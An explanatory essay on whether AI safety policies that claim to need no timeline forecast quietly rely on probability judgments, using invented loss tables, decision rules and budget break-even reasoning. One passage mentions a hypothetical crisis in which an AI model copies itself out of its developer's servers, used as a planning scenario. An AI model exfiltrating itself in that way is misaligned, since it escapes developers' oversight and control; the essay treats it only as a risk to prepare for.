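# Hidden probability judgments in AI safety policies that claim to need no forecast

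## What is a forecast-free AI safety policy, and why do people want one?

A forecast-free AI safety policy is one that its advocates say they can justify without assigning probabilities to when advanced AI will arrive or how much harm it will do. Suppose a government is considering a permanent office to test new AI models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user design a pathogen. Officials who expect very powerful AI by 2030 want the office because they think the danger is close. Officials who expect it around 2050 can want the same office, since it takes years to train staff and develop reliable tests, and the tests have some use in the meantime. The government can then fund the office without settling which group is right.

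Each group of officials has a timeline, a view about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of an industrial revolution. A careful timeline is a probability distribution, such as a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2045. People making a decision face deep uncertainty when they do not know the probabilities of the possible futures or cannot agree on them.

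The textbook way to choose between options is by expected value. The decision maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If a $1 million measure would prevent a $200 million loss that otherwise has a 2 percent chance of happening, its expected benefit is $4 million, so it is worth buying. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can supply that probability. Advocates of forecast-free policy therefore look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. This usually means satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a set standard rather than searching for the best one. Some advocates also rely on triggers, which are observable conditions, such as a test result or the amount of computing power used to train a model, that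 set off a required action.

### The trouble with the forecasts

Policymakers have good reasons to want policies that don't depend on AI timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organization RAND, compares the main methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is close to transformative AI, but the definition covers only what a system can do, not how much it changes the economy.

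Forecasting methods give different dates for human-level AI. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2047. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many forecasters, the median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. Compute-centric models project when the computing power available for training will reach some threshold, often an estimate of the human brain's capacity. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, gave a median around 2050, and analysts who put newer data into similar models get dates around 2030.

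Some of this spread is an artifact, because the survey was more than two years old by the time of the comparison and Metaculus needs a target that somebody can check, which tends to be an easier one. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The wording of a question affects forecasts as much as the method does. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine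 intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by the time that economic deployment takes, but the definition concerns what people could build, so deployment cannot fully explain the gap. Even when the definition stays the same, answers can shift by ten to 15 years with the framing of the question, such as whether researchers ask for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability or for the probability that it will happen by a given year.

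The RAND review discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. The researchers report correcting wrong citations and conflated concepts in the drafts, but at least one conflation remains. In its discussion of wording effects, the review gives "high-level machine intelligence" a definition from an older survey, which requires only that machines match a typical human in most professions. The figures are right, but readers should check the definitions against the original.

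Forecasters also have no track record on AGI, because it would arrive only once and has not arrived yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not tell experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier failed ones. Forecasters can at least build a record on nearer questions, one of which has just been resolved. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the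 proof in 2035. This is a single case, but the question was clear and the forecast was off by about nine years.

### Forecasts that moved within months

A policy built on the forecasts of early 2026 would already have needed revision. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes regular updates. In April, its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

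By November, however, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even under their most aggressive August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also put a 35 to 65 percent chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

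Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government considering a slowdown therefore cannot read these figures as a prediction of what will happen under its own policy.

The new evidence did not bring agreement. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below even. Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, but then grew less comfortable with them. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman research ability to superhuman ability at everything else, because AI may lack data from other fields. Tadepalli argues that the METR report contains no evidence about that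 step.

### Proposals that try to do without them

Sarma and colleagues respond to the disagreement with a framework for decisions that "does not require resolving the uncertainty about AGI timing". They model it on defense planning, where planners may argue about the odds of a crisis over Taiwan but prepare for it anyway because it is plausible and the consequences would be grave.

The framework starts from a disagreement about whether it is worse to prepare for AGI too early or too late. One side argues that planning for an early date is safer. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have built some useful institutions early. Critics answer that early preparation has less visible downsides, such as compliance rules that favor large firms,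 or research that nobody ever pursues. Sarma and colleagues don't take a side and look for actions that help whether AGI arrives early or late.

They recommend four measures whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some quite different technical route: technical expertise inside government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, methods for tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. They acknowledge that other measures in the framework depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense if they are long. They say governments should be open about that dependence and revisit such measures as evidence comes in.

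They also match the response to the domain. Security measures should follow the abilities a model has demonstrated, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Support for research, talent and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts. Labor policy can wait for visible job losses or wage effects if the government has already built the retraining programs and benefit systems.

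Drawing on crisis management, Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that planners who predict first and then act under deep uncertainty end up either gridlocked, because the parties cannot agree on assumptions, or overconfident, with a plan that fails when events depart from those assumptions. The alternative is robust decision making, in which analysts test each candidate strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the ones in which it fails.

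Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. Two companies can compare what each would do if a model copied itself out of its developer's servers, even if they disagree about how likely that is.

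Mowshowitz reasons in a similar but looser way. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Three forms, and the objection to them

These proposals come in three forms, which a single policy can combine. Some consist of measures useful in any future, like the testing office. Others start from a set of scenarios and keep only the measures that hold up in all of them. The rest are rules that take effect when a specified trigger occurs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have rules of this last kind. Each ties stricter safeguards to the results of capability tests, so in principle nobody has to predict when a model will reach a given capability.

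The objection is that each of these forms leaves something unspecified, and that whoever specifies it makes a choice that acts like a judgment about likelihood.

Knowing that a measure would be useful in any future does not settle how much to spend on it. The testing office would be useful in both 2030 and 2050 whether it had 20 staff or 2,000. A government that stops at 20 behaves as though the harm that the other 1,980 might prevent were unlikely or small. Sarma and colleagues concede something similar when they remark that the argument from lopsided costs, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

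The timing of the spending carries a judgment too. Sarma and colleagues accept that under the shortest credible timelines, with human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, many of their preparations may not mature in time. Those preparations are therefore worth a good deal in most futures and perhaps very little in the nearest ones. A government that puts its money there, and not into measures it could have ready in months, is betting that it has the time. (The same authors advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which pulls the other way.)

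Scenario planners have to choose which futures to include, and leaving one out affects the plan in the same way as giving it a probability of zero. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue on their present course, though perhaps at varying rates. They call a long stagnation plausible but do not develop it in detail. Mengesha's panel would have to make the same choice about every scenario it considered. Mowshowitz says openly that 2027 belongs in the plan because its probability is well above zero.

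In a policy that uses triggers, the probability judgment is made when someone sets the limit. Lowering the limit reduces the harm that occurs before anyone acts, but it also sets off more costly responses to models that would have done no harm. To choose a limit, a regulator needs some idea of how likely harm is below it and whether the response can be in place soon enough after a model crosses it. Sarma and colleagues suggest several triggers for reassessing plans but warn against treating them as automatic trip wires.

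The objection is that if a plan would be the best available only under certain probabilities, anyone who rejects those probabilities has a reason to reject the plan, whether or not officials wrote them down. This doesn't prove that officials privately hold a forecast, since they may have set the budget by asking what the legislature would pay.

### The date and the harm

It also matters which probability is hidden. One is the probability of a date, that transformative AI arrives by a given year. The other is the probability of a harm, given that it has arrived. For harm from such AI by 2035, the two combine by multiplication:

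P(harm by 2035) = P(arrival by 2035) × P(harm by 2035, given arrival by 2035)

Suppose one official gives arrival by 2035 an 80 percent chance and harm after arrival a 1 percent chance, while a colleague puts them at 20 percent and 4 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives both officials a 0.8 percent chance of harm. If they also agree about the size of the loss and how well a measure would prevent it, they can support the same budget despite disagreeing about both probabilities. Two officials with identical timelines, however, may want quite different policies because one thinks harm is 20 times as likely as the other does.

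A policy can therefore be neutral about dates and still depend heavily on a view about harm. A rule that bars the release of any model that fails a pathogen test works the same way in 2027 and in 2045, but whether it is sensible depends on how likely someone is to use such a model to kill people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base AI policy on estimates of this kind. Conversely, advocates of the wait-and-see approach to labor policy can leave open how many jobs will be lost, but they need the losses to come slowly enough for a government to react. Sarma and colleagues say explicitly that the approach assumes disruption spread over years.

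Mengesha offers the registry to parties who cannot agree on probabilities. In the same paper, Mengesha holds that preventive investment still dominates the expected-value calculations for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Those calculations require a probability of the harm.

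## Can a decision rule do without probabilities?

Several well-known rules for choosing between policies need no probabilities. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) mentions two. An official can sometimes rank options by dominance, when one does at least as well as another whatever happens, and can also judge every option by its worst outcome. Neither rule requires the official to say when AI will arrive. A small example can show whether the resulting policies are neutral about timelines.

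### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government must choose between heavy early action on AI safety, moderate action, and waiting. Transformative AI may arrive early, late, or somewhere in between. The table shows the total loss for each combination of policy and arrival date, in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent. The figures are invented.

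| Policy | AI arrives early | AI arrives at a middling date | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy early action | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Moderate action | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Heavy action loses 25 if AI comes late, because the government has paid for preparations long before it needed them. Waiting loses nothing if AI comes late, but loses 100 if AI comes early.

An official who wants to minimise the worst loss compares the largest figure in each row. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum gain. An official who follows minimax regret first calculates the regret for each cell, which is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same future. The smallest losses are 40 if AI comes early, 20 if it comes at a middling date and 0 if it comes late. The regrets, in the same order, are 0, 10 and 25 for heavy action, 20, 0 and 10 for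 moderate action, and 60, 20 and 0 for waiting. The official then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The equal-weights rule, also known as the Laplace criterion, treats the three futures as equally likely and chooses the policy with the lowest average loss. A stricter official might insist that a measure cause no loss if AI arrives late. An official who uses robust satisficing sets a limit on acceptable loss and counts the futures in which each policy stays within it.

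| What the official compares | Heavy | Moderate | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 40 | 60 | 100 | Heavy |
| Largest regret | 25 | 20 | 60 | Moderate |
| Average loss with equal weights | 31.7 | 30 | 46.7 | Moderate |
| Loss if AI comes late (must be zero) | 25 | 10 | 0 | Waiting |
| Futures within a limit of 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Heavy |
| Futures within a limit of 25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Moderate |
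| Futures within a limit of 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Waiting |

Each of the three policies is best under some reasonable-sounding rule. Robust satisficing alone can lead to any of them, depending on the limit chosen.

### The probabilities under which each policy is best

To find the implied weights, call the probability of early arrival s and the probability of middling arrival m, which leaves 1 − s − m for late arrival. The expected losses are then:

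Heavy: 40s + 30m + 25(1 − s − m) = 25 + 15s + 5m

Moderate: 60s + 20m + 10(1 − s − m) = 10 + 50s + 10m

Waiting: 100s + 40m

Heavy action beats moderate action when 25 + 15s + 5m is less than 10 + 50s + 10m, which simplifies to s > (3 − m)/7. Moderate action beats waiting when s > (1 − 3m)/5. The threshold for heavy action is always higher, so moderate action is best when s lies between the two.

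For someone who gives middling arrival a 30 percent chance, moderate action is the best policy if they put the chance of early arrival between 2 percent and about 39 percent. Whatever chance they give middling arrival, heavy action can be best only if they put the chance of early arrival above one third, and it is always best if they put it above 43 percent. Waiting is best only if they put the chance of late arrival above two thirds.

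Given these losses, an official who demands that a measure cost nothing if AI comes late will end up with the one policy that makes sense only for people who are fairly confident that AI is a long way off, even though the demand sounds like prudence with public money.

The same conditions hold if the official uses regrets instead of losses. Converting losses to regrets subtracts the same amount from all three policies' losses in any given future, so the policy with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest expected regret.

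### Wald's theorem and its conditions

Each of the three policies turned out to be best under some probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proved a more general result around 1950. His complete class theorem says that, under certain conditions, anyone who chooses a policy that isn't best under any probabilities could have chosen one that is best under some, and done at least as well in every future.

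Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, prove the version that applies to the table. They assume finitely many futures, finite losses, a decision maker who may choose between policies by lottery, and some technical conditions that any short list of policies meets. Under these assumptions, every admissible policy has the lowest expected loss for at least one set of probabilities.

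The proof treats the three losses of each policy as the coordinates of a point in space. Lotteries between policies fill in the space between the points, so the set has no dents. No other point in the set has losses as low as an admissible point's in every future and lower in some, so a flat plane can touch the set at the admissible point with every other point on or above the plane. The tilt of the plane gives each future a weight of zero or more, and dividing each weight by their sum turns the weights into probabilities.

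Polson and Zantedeschi point out that some of these probabilities may be zero, so an admissible policy may be best only for someone who rules out one of the futures. Conversely, if the list of futures is finite, a policy that is best under probabilities all above zero is always admissible.

When an official minimises the worst loss, the matching probabilities are called the least favourable prior. (A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing further evidence.) The least favourable prior is the one that makes the expected loss of the best available policy as high as possible. In the table, it puts all the probability on early arrival. Heavy action then loses 40, less than any alternative, and it never loses more than that in the other futures. The official therefore chooses the same policy as someone certain that AI will arrive early, though a 43 percent probability of early arrival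 would be enough to justify it.

The least favourable prior for regret is less extreme, at 3/7 for early arrival and 4/7 for late, and heavy and moderate action tie under it. An official willing to use a lottery could choose heavy action with probability 2/7 and moderate action otherwise, which would cut the largest expected regret from 20 under moderate action alone to about 14.

Lotteries matter because they can dominate a policy that no single policy dominates. Suppose officials add a policy of light action that loses 85 if AI comes early, 35 at a middling date and 8 if it comes late. None of the other three policies dominates it. But a fair coin toss between moderate action and waiting has expected losses of 80, 30 and 5, which are lower in every future. So whatever the probabilities, at least one of moderate action and waiting has a lower expected loss than light action.

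Cheng and Börgers (2023) show in *Dominance and Optimality* that this pattern is general. When the list of options is finite, an option is best under some belief if no mixture of the others dominates it. It is not enough that no single option dominates it, because it may still not be best under any belief.

An official could easily choose light action by following rules that use no probabilities. With an acceptance limit of 9, light action and waiting tie, because each stays within the limit only if AI comes late. If the official breaks the tie by comparing worst losses, light action wins, because its worst loss is 85 and that of waiting is 100. People who reason by expected value will call this a mistake. The official can answer that governments do not set AI policy by tossing coins, and that neither moderate action nor waiting is better than light action in every future. Whether or not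 it is a mistake, the choice does not rest on a timeline, so not every policy has implied weights.

The theorem also weakens when the futures no longer form a short list. AI might arrive at any moment from now on, with no last possible year. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that the link between admissible choices and probabilities can fail once the unknown quantity may be any real number. The standard example is estimating the average of a bell curve from a sample. The sample average is an admissible estimate, but it isn't the best estimate under any ordinary prior. It is only the limit of a series of estimates that are each best under some ordinary prior.

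Wald proved results for infinitely many states, but under conditions that Duanmu and Roy call quite strong. Roughly, the states must form a closed and bounded set, and losses must change smoothly from one state to the next for all policies at once. The bell-curve problem doesn't meet these conditions if losses grow with the square of the error. Duanmu and Roy prove a version with weaker conditions. If the range of states is closed and bounded and expected losses vary continuously, a choice is best under some prior exactly when no rival beats it by a fixed margin in every state. This covers arrival dates between a fixed first and last year, provided losses don't jump, as they might on the date a treaty takes effect.

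Policy analysts normally work with a finite set of scenarios, so the finite version is usually the relevant one. In practice, its main weakness is its assumption about lotteries.

### Does counting futures amount to weighting them?

Robust satisficing looks less like a probability calculation than the other rules do, since the official only counts the futures in which a policy does well enough. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) doubt that it avoids probabilities. They examine the version that RAND researchers recommend for robust decision making, a method that tests strategies against many simulated futures, and they start with two of the rule's precursors.

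In a 1972 paper, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta considered planning in stages, where a first decision closes off some later plans. They measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves within reach. They noted that this measure is equivalent to the equal-weights rule if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0.

The same holds for the table. With a limit of 25, moderate action is acceptable in two futures out of three, so under equal weights it has a two-thirds chance of being acceptable. With a limit of 40 the count favours heavy action, while the equal-weights average of the losses favours moderate action. The futures have the same weights in both calculations. The answers differ because anyone who only counts passes and failures treats a loss of 60 and a loss of 100 as equally bad. (Equal weights also depend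 on how the analyst divides up the futures, a problem that *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) illustrates by splitting one state into two duplicates.)

The other ancestor is the domain criterion, which Starr proposed in 1966 and RAND researchers cite as an inspiration. The official considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, weights them all equally, and chooses the policy that is best under the largest share of them. In the table, moderate action is best under about 55 percent of the assignments, heavy action under 38 percent and waiting under 7 percent, so the official chooses moderate action.

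Starr thought this rule better than the equal-weights rule because a choice based on a single set of probabilities is too sensitive to that set. But the average of all the possible assignments gives each of the three futures a chance of one third, so an official who regards the assignments as equally likely is still giving the futures equal weights.

Starr's domain criterion has another defect, which Mogensen and Thorstad compare to vote-splitting in elections. Suppose officials draft two versions of moderate action with slightly different budgets, and each is best under about half of the assignments that favoured moderate action before. Each version now has a share of about 28 percent, so heavy action wins with 38 percent, although nothing about the world or the merits of heavy action has changed. Satisficing, which counts the assignments under which each policy is good enough, avoids this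 problem because both versions can be good enough under the same assignment. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to prefer satisficing to the domain criterion.

Advocates of robustness worry that a policy that is best under one best guess may be terrible under other probabilities the evidence also allows. Working with a set of probabilities doesn't remove that worry if an official then bases the choice on only one of them. Suppose the official must choose between heavy action, moderate action and waiting, and the evidence allows any chance of early arrival from 10 to 50 percent, with the chance of middling arrival fixed at 30 percent. A cautious official compares the policies' highest expected losses, which all occur when the chance of early arrival is 50 percent. Those losses are 34 for heavy action, 38 for moderate action and 62 for waiting, so the official chooses heavy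 action. Yet moderate action is the best policy when the chance is between 10 and about 39 percent, which is 71 percent of the range.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of probabilities to a committee in which each assignment is a member, and object that this kind of rule gives the most extreme members too much power. But saying that more of the committee favours moderate action requires measuring the size of the two groups. The figure of 71 percent already depends on counting every percentage point equally.

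A measure of this kind looks like a probability distribution over probabilities, so it faces an objection that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. Anyone with such a distribution can average it to get a single probability for each future. In the example, the average chance of early arrival is 30 percent. An official who calculates this average has a precise forecast, which is supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty.

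Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reason to deny that the share of probability functions favouring a policy is itself a probability. A probability distribution has to range over a set of possibilities exactly one of which is true. On a view of evidence they take from the philosopher James Joyce, when evidence is incomplete, the correct state of mind is itself imprecise, and the whole set of functions represents it. No single function in the set is the right one, so the set doesn't meet that requirement.

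They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The measure may appeal to us only because we implicitly treat it as a probability. Writers on deep uncertainty also tend to call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist.

The claim to avoid probabilities is weaker still when the official counts futures, as analysts who use robust decision making more often do. AI will arrive early, at a middling date, or late, and exactly one of these will turn out to be true, so they are the sort of thing to which people assign probabilities. A rule that counts each future once relies on something that behaves like a uniform distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to deny that such a rule uses probabilities implicitly.

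This seems generally right, but there is an exception that matters for AI timelines. In the table, every policy does worse the earlier AI comes, so whatever the limit, a policy that is acceptable in one future is also acceptable in all the later ones. With a limit of 25, moderate action is acceptable in the middling and late futures, while heavy action and waiting are acceptable only in the late one. Moderate action therefore ranks first whatever weights the official gives the futures, as long as the middling one has some weight.

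Counting the futures in which a policy is acceptable requires weighting those futures when the policy does better if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Suppose a halt to the training of advanced models would lose 10 if AI were otherwise going to arrive early, 70 at a middling date and 90 if it were a long way off. If the largest acceptable loss is 25, the halt is acceptable only in the early future, and moderate action is acceptable only in the other two. An official who prefers moderate action because it is acceptable in more futures has weighted the three equally. Someone who thinks early arrival is more likely than not would find the halt more likely to be acceptable.

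When the count needs no weights, the acceptance limit determines the choice. An official who thinks all losses above 25 are equally bad can choose moderate action with almost no view about timelines. But if a loss of 100 is worse than a loss of 60, as most people would say, the official has discarded information, and the implied weights calculated from the full losses apply again.

The halt also shows a problem with setting the limit in terms of regret, as robust decision making usually does. Once a halt is possible, the smallest loss available in the early future falls from 40 to 10. The largest regret rises to 30 for heavy action and 50 for moderate action, and it is 90 for both waiting and the halt. An official who follows minimax regret therefore switches from moderate to heavy action because the halt is available, even though nobody intends to choose it.

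Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the other options. They add that such a limit suits catastrophic risks better. A climate that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but in that case nobody would have any regret in the technical sense.

### From a choice back to a belief

Most policy choices fit a wide range of beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, so an official's choice does not reveal a particular timeline. For example, if two officials both put the chance of middling arrival at 30 percent, but one puts early arrival at 5 percent and the other at 35 percent, both should choose moderate action. A choice to wait is more informative because it fits only a narrow range of beliefs.

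Even that holds only if everyone accepts the losses in the table. Expected loss depends only on the product of loss and probability in each future, so an observer cannot infer the two separately from a choice.

Suppose an official accepts the table and gives early, middling and late arrival chances of 20, 40 and 40 percent. The expected losses are 30 for heavy action, 24 for moderate action and 36 for waiting. A colleague thinks early arrival would be twice as damaging under every policy, with losses of 80, 120 and 200, but gives it a chance of only about 11 percent and splits the rest equally between middling and late arrival. The colleague's expected losses are about 33, 27 and 40. Each is larger by the same proportion, so the two officials rank the policies identically. The same would hold if they considered any other policy, provided the colleague still put its early losses at twice the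 official's figure, so their decisions can't show which of them thinks early arrival more likely.

Some patterns of choice don't fit any assignment of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball drawn is red than if it is black, which makes sense if they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Since yellow wins both of those bets, this makes sense only if they think black is more likely than red. They seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds.

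An official choosing AI policies might similarly prefer measures whose chances of success are well understood. Inferring one set of weights from several such decisions would then produce a contradiction. Psychologists and economists disagree about what causes the pattern. Nehring (2016) notes that it might be a response to ambiguity, but could also come from different attitudes to risk for different sources of uncertainty, or from people failing to use their own probabilities consistently.

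Despite this, there is a well-known way to argue from choices to beliefs, using representation theorems. These show that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules can be described as maximising expected value with one particular assignment of probabilities. The philosopher Bradley criticises the use of these theorems to show that rational belief must take that form, and prefers to represent belief with a set of such assignments. Bradley's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics deals with decisions such as building flood defences before anyone knows the distribution of future floods. The theorems also don't apply to Ellsberg's subjects, because their choices break the consistency rules.

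An implied weight is therefore better read as a condition for justifying the policy than as someone's belief. If a critic doubts that AI will come late, officials who choose to wait can answer by disputing the estimated losses or by rejecting expected value as the standard.

### Putting the probabilities last

People who use robust methods could reasonably object that much of this overlooks the methods' purpose. Helgeson argues that they contribute most before anyone chooses a policy. A textbook decision problem starts with a finished table of policies, futures and outcomes. In practice somebody has to draw up that table, and decision theory offers little guidance on how to do it.

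Helgeson describes a simplified study by Brown and colleagues of the reservoirs that supply Boston. They started with the existing system and a target of meeting the city's full demand for water with 95 percent reliability, rather than with a climate forecast. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature under which the system would miss the target. Helgeson labels the two resulting states "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then have to judge only how likely the future is to be "Too Dry", which is much easier than giving a detailed regional forecast.

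As Helgeson says, the simplification has drawbacks. The dry state includes both slight and severe shortages, so nobody can put a single figure on its cost. The line is also specific to the policy the analysts started with, and may be less useful for comparing others.

On this view, probabilities come in at the end, to answer one question that matters to the decision. The conditions worked out from the loss table can be used in the same way. Officials choosing between moderate and heavy action need only judge whether the chance of early arrival is above or below roughly 40 percent, not forecast a full timeline. Robalino and Lempert mapped the probabilities that favour each policy in this way in a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, which Mogensen and Thorstad discuss.

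Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND say that robust decision making "does not determine the best strategy" but shows decision makers the main trade-offs. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that much of the method's value lies in showing these trade-offs. They also point out that the same researchers recommend robustness and satisficing as criteria suited to deep uncertainty, and that any tool for helping people decide must assume something about what makes a decision good. For example, an analyst who shows officials in how many futures each policy succeeds is suggesting that they compare policies by that number.

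The other part of the defence is that robust methods guard against fragile calculations. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome recommends estimating the probabilities as well as one can and then maximising expected value. Suppose an official follows this advice with AI and puts early arrival at 1 percent and middling arrival at 20 percent. The expected loss is 9 for waiting and 12.5 for moderate action, so the official waits. If the chance of early arrival should have been 30 percent, the expected loss is 38 for waiting and 27 for moderate action. The expected loss from moderate action is therefore 3.5 higher than from waiting under the official's estimate, but 11 lower under the corrected one.

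Looking at both cases is better than looking only at the best guess, because it shows that moderate action gives up a known amount in return for protection. Whether that trade is worthwhile still depends on how likely the official thinks the 30 percent figure is to be right. By expected value, the official should choose moderate action if there is more than about a 24 percent chance that the right figure is 30 percent rather than 1 percent.

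## What likelihood does a safety budget imply?

A measure that costs C and averts a loss of L is worth buying, by expected value, when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L, the measure's break-even probability. A $10 million warning system that would avert a $10 billion loss has a break-even probability of 0.1 percent. Anyone who accepts both figures but refuses to buy the system is acting as though the probability of the loss were below 0.1 percent.

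If the system would avert only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 1 percent, so applying the rule also requires an estimate of how well the measure works. Each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose misuse of an AI model would cost $100 billion. The first $10 million a year for a testing office prevents a fifth of the expected harm, the next $10 million another twentieth, and the next another hundredth. These steps break even at yearly probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 1 percent. A government that stops at $20 million is acting as though the probability lies between 0.2 and 1 percent.

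Dividing the whole $20 million budget by the harm it prevents, which is a quarter of the total, gives a different break-even probability of 0.08 percent. Above that probability, a $20 million office is better than none, but between 0.08 and 0.2 percent a $10 million office would be better still.

### RAND's argument from lopsided costs

Sarma and colleagues use the C/L rule without numbers when they advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They argue that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building the capacity to evaluate AI systems earlier than necessary.

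Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the probability this requires. A government that builds early wastes the cost of building, C, if AI arrives late. A government that waits suffers the loss from being unprepared, L, if AI arrives early, but it has saved C, so its net loss is L − C. If p is the chance of early arrival, building early is better when p(L − C) > (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p > C/L. If L is ten times C, planners should assume the short timeline only if they give it more than a 10 percent chance. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

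Sarma and colleagues don't give the ratio. They limit the advice to plausible timelines, but someone has to judge whether a timeline is likely enough to count as plausible. The advice is probably still sound for a testing office. The office is cheap, and much of its staff and equipment would still be useful if AI came late, so only part of its cost is at risk. This argument is much weaker for a long halt to AI training, where C could be a large share of L.

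The rule also shows why, as they warn, lopsided costs can seem to justify almost any precaution. As L grows, the break-even probability C/L shrinks towards zero. If the loss is $10 quadrillion, a billion-dollar measure that would certainly prevent it breaks even when the probability of the loss is 1 in 10 million.

But a large L doesn't make a measure effective, and some precautions increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that cripple the defensive uses of today's AI tools. Suppose a rule makes a catastrophic cyberattack less likely by keeping a model from attackers, but more likely by keeping it from defenders. L multiplies both effects, so however large the catastrophe, the rule reduces expected harm only if the first effect is larger.

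### Working backwards from spending

In the 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner divided what society spends each year to guard against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. He treated the result as the yearly probability that the spending implies, and called the method inverse cost-benefit analysis. If the implied probability is far below the best available estimate, society should spend more.

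Asteroids are Posner's clearest case. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of his book, reports that about $4 million a year was spent on assessing and avoiding the risk. Posner reckoned that a two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion, so the spending implied a strike probability of about 1 in 800 million. Posner concluded that spending was too low because the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000, roughly 3,000 times higher.

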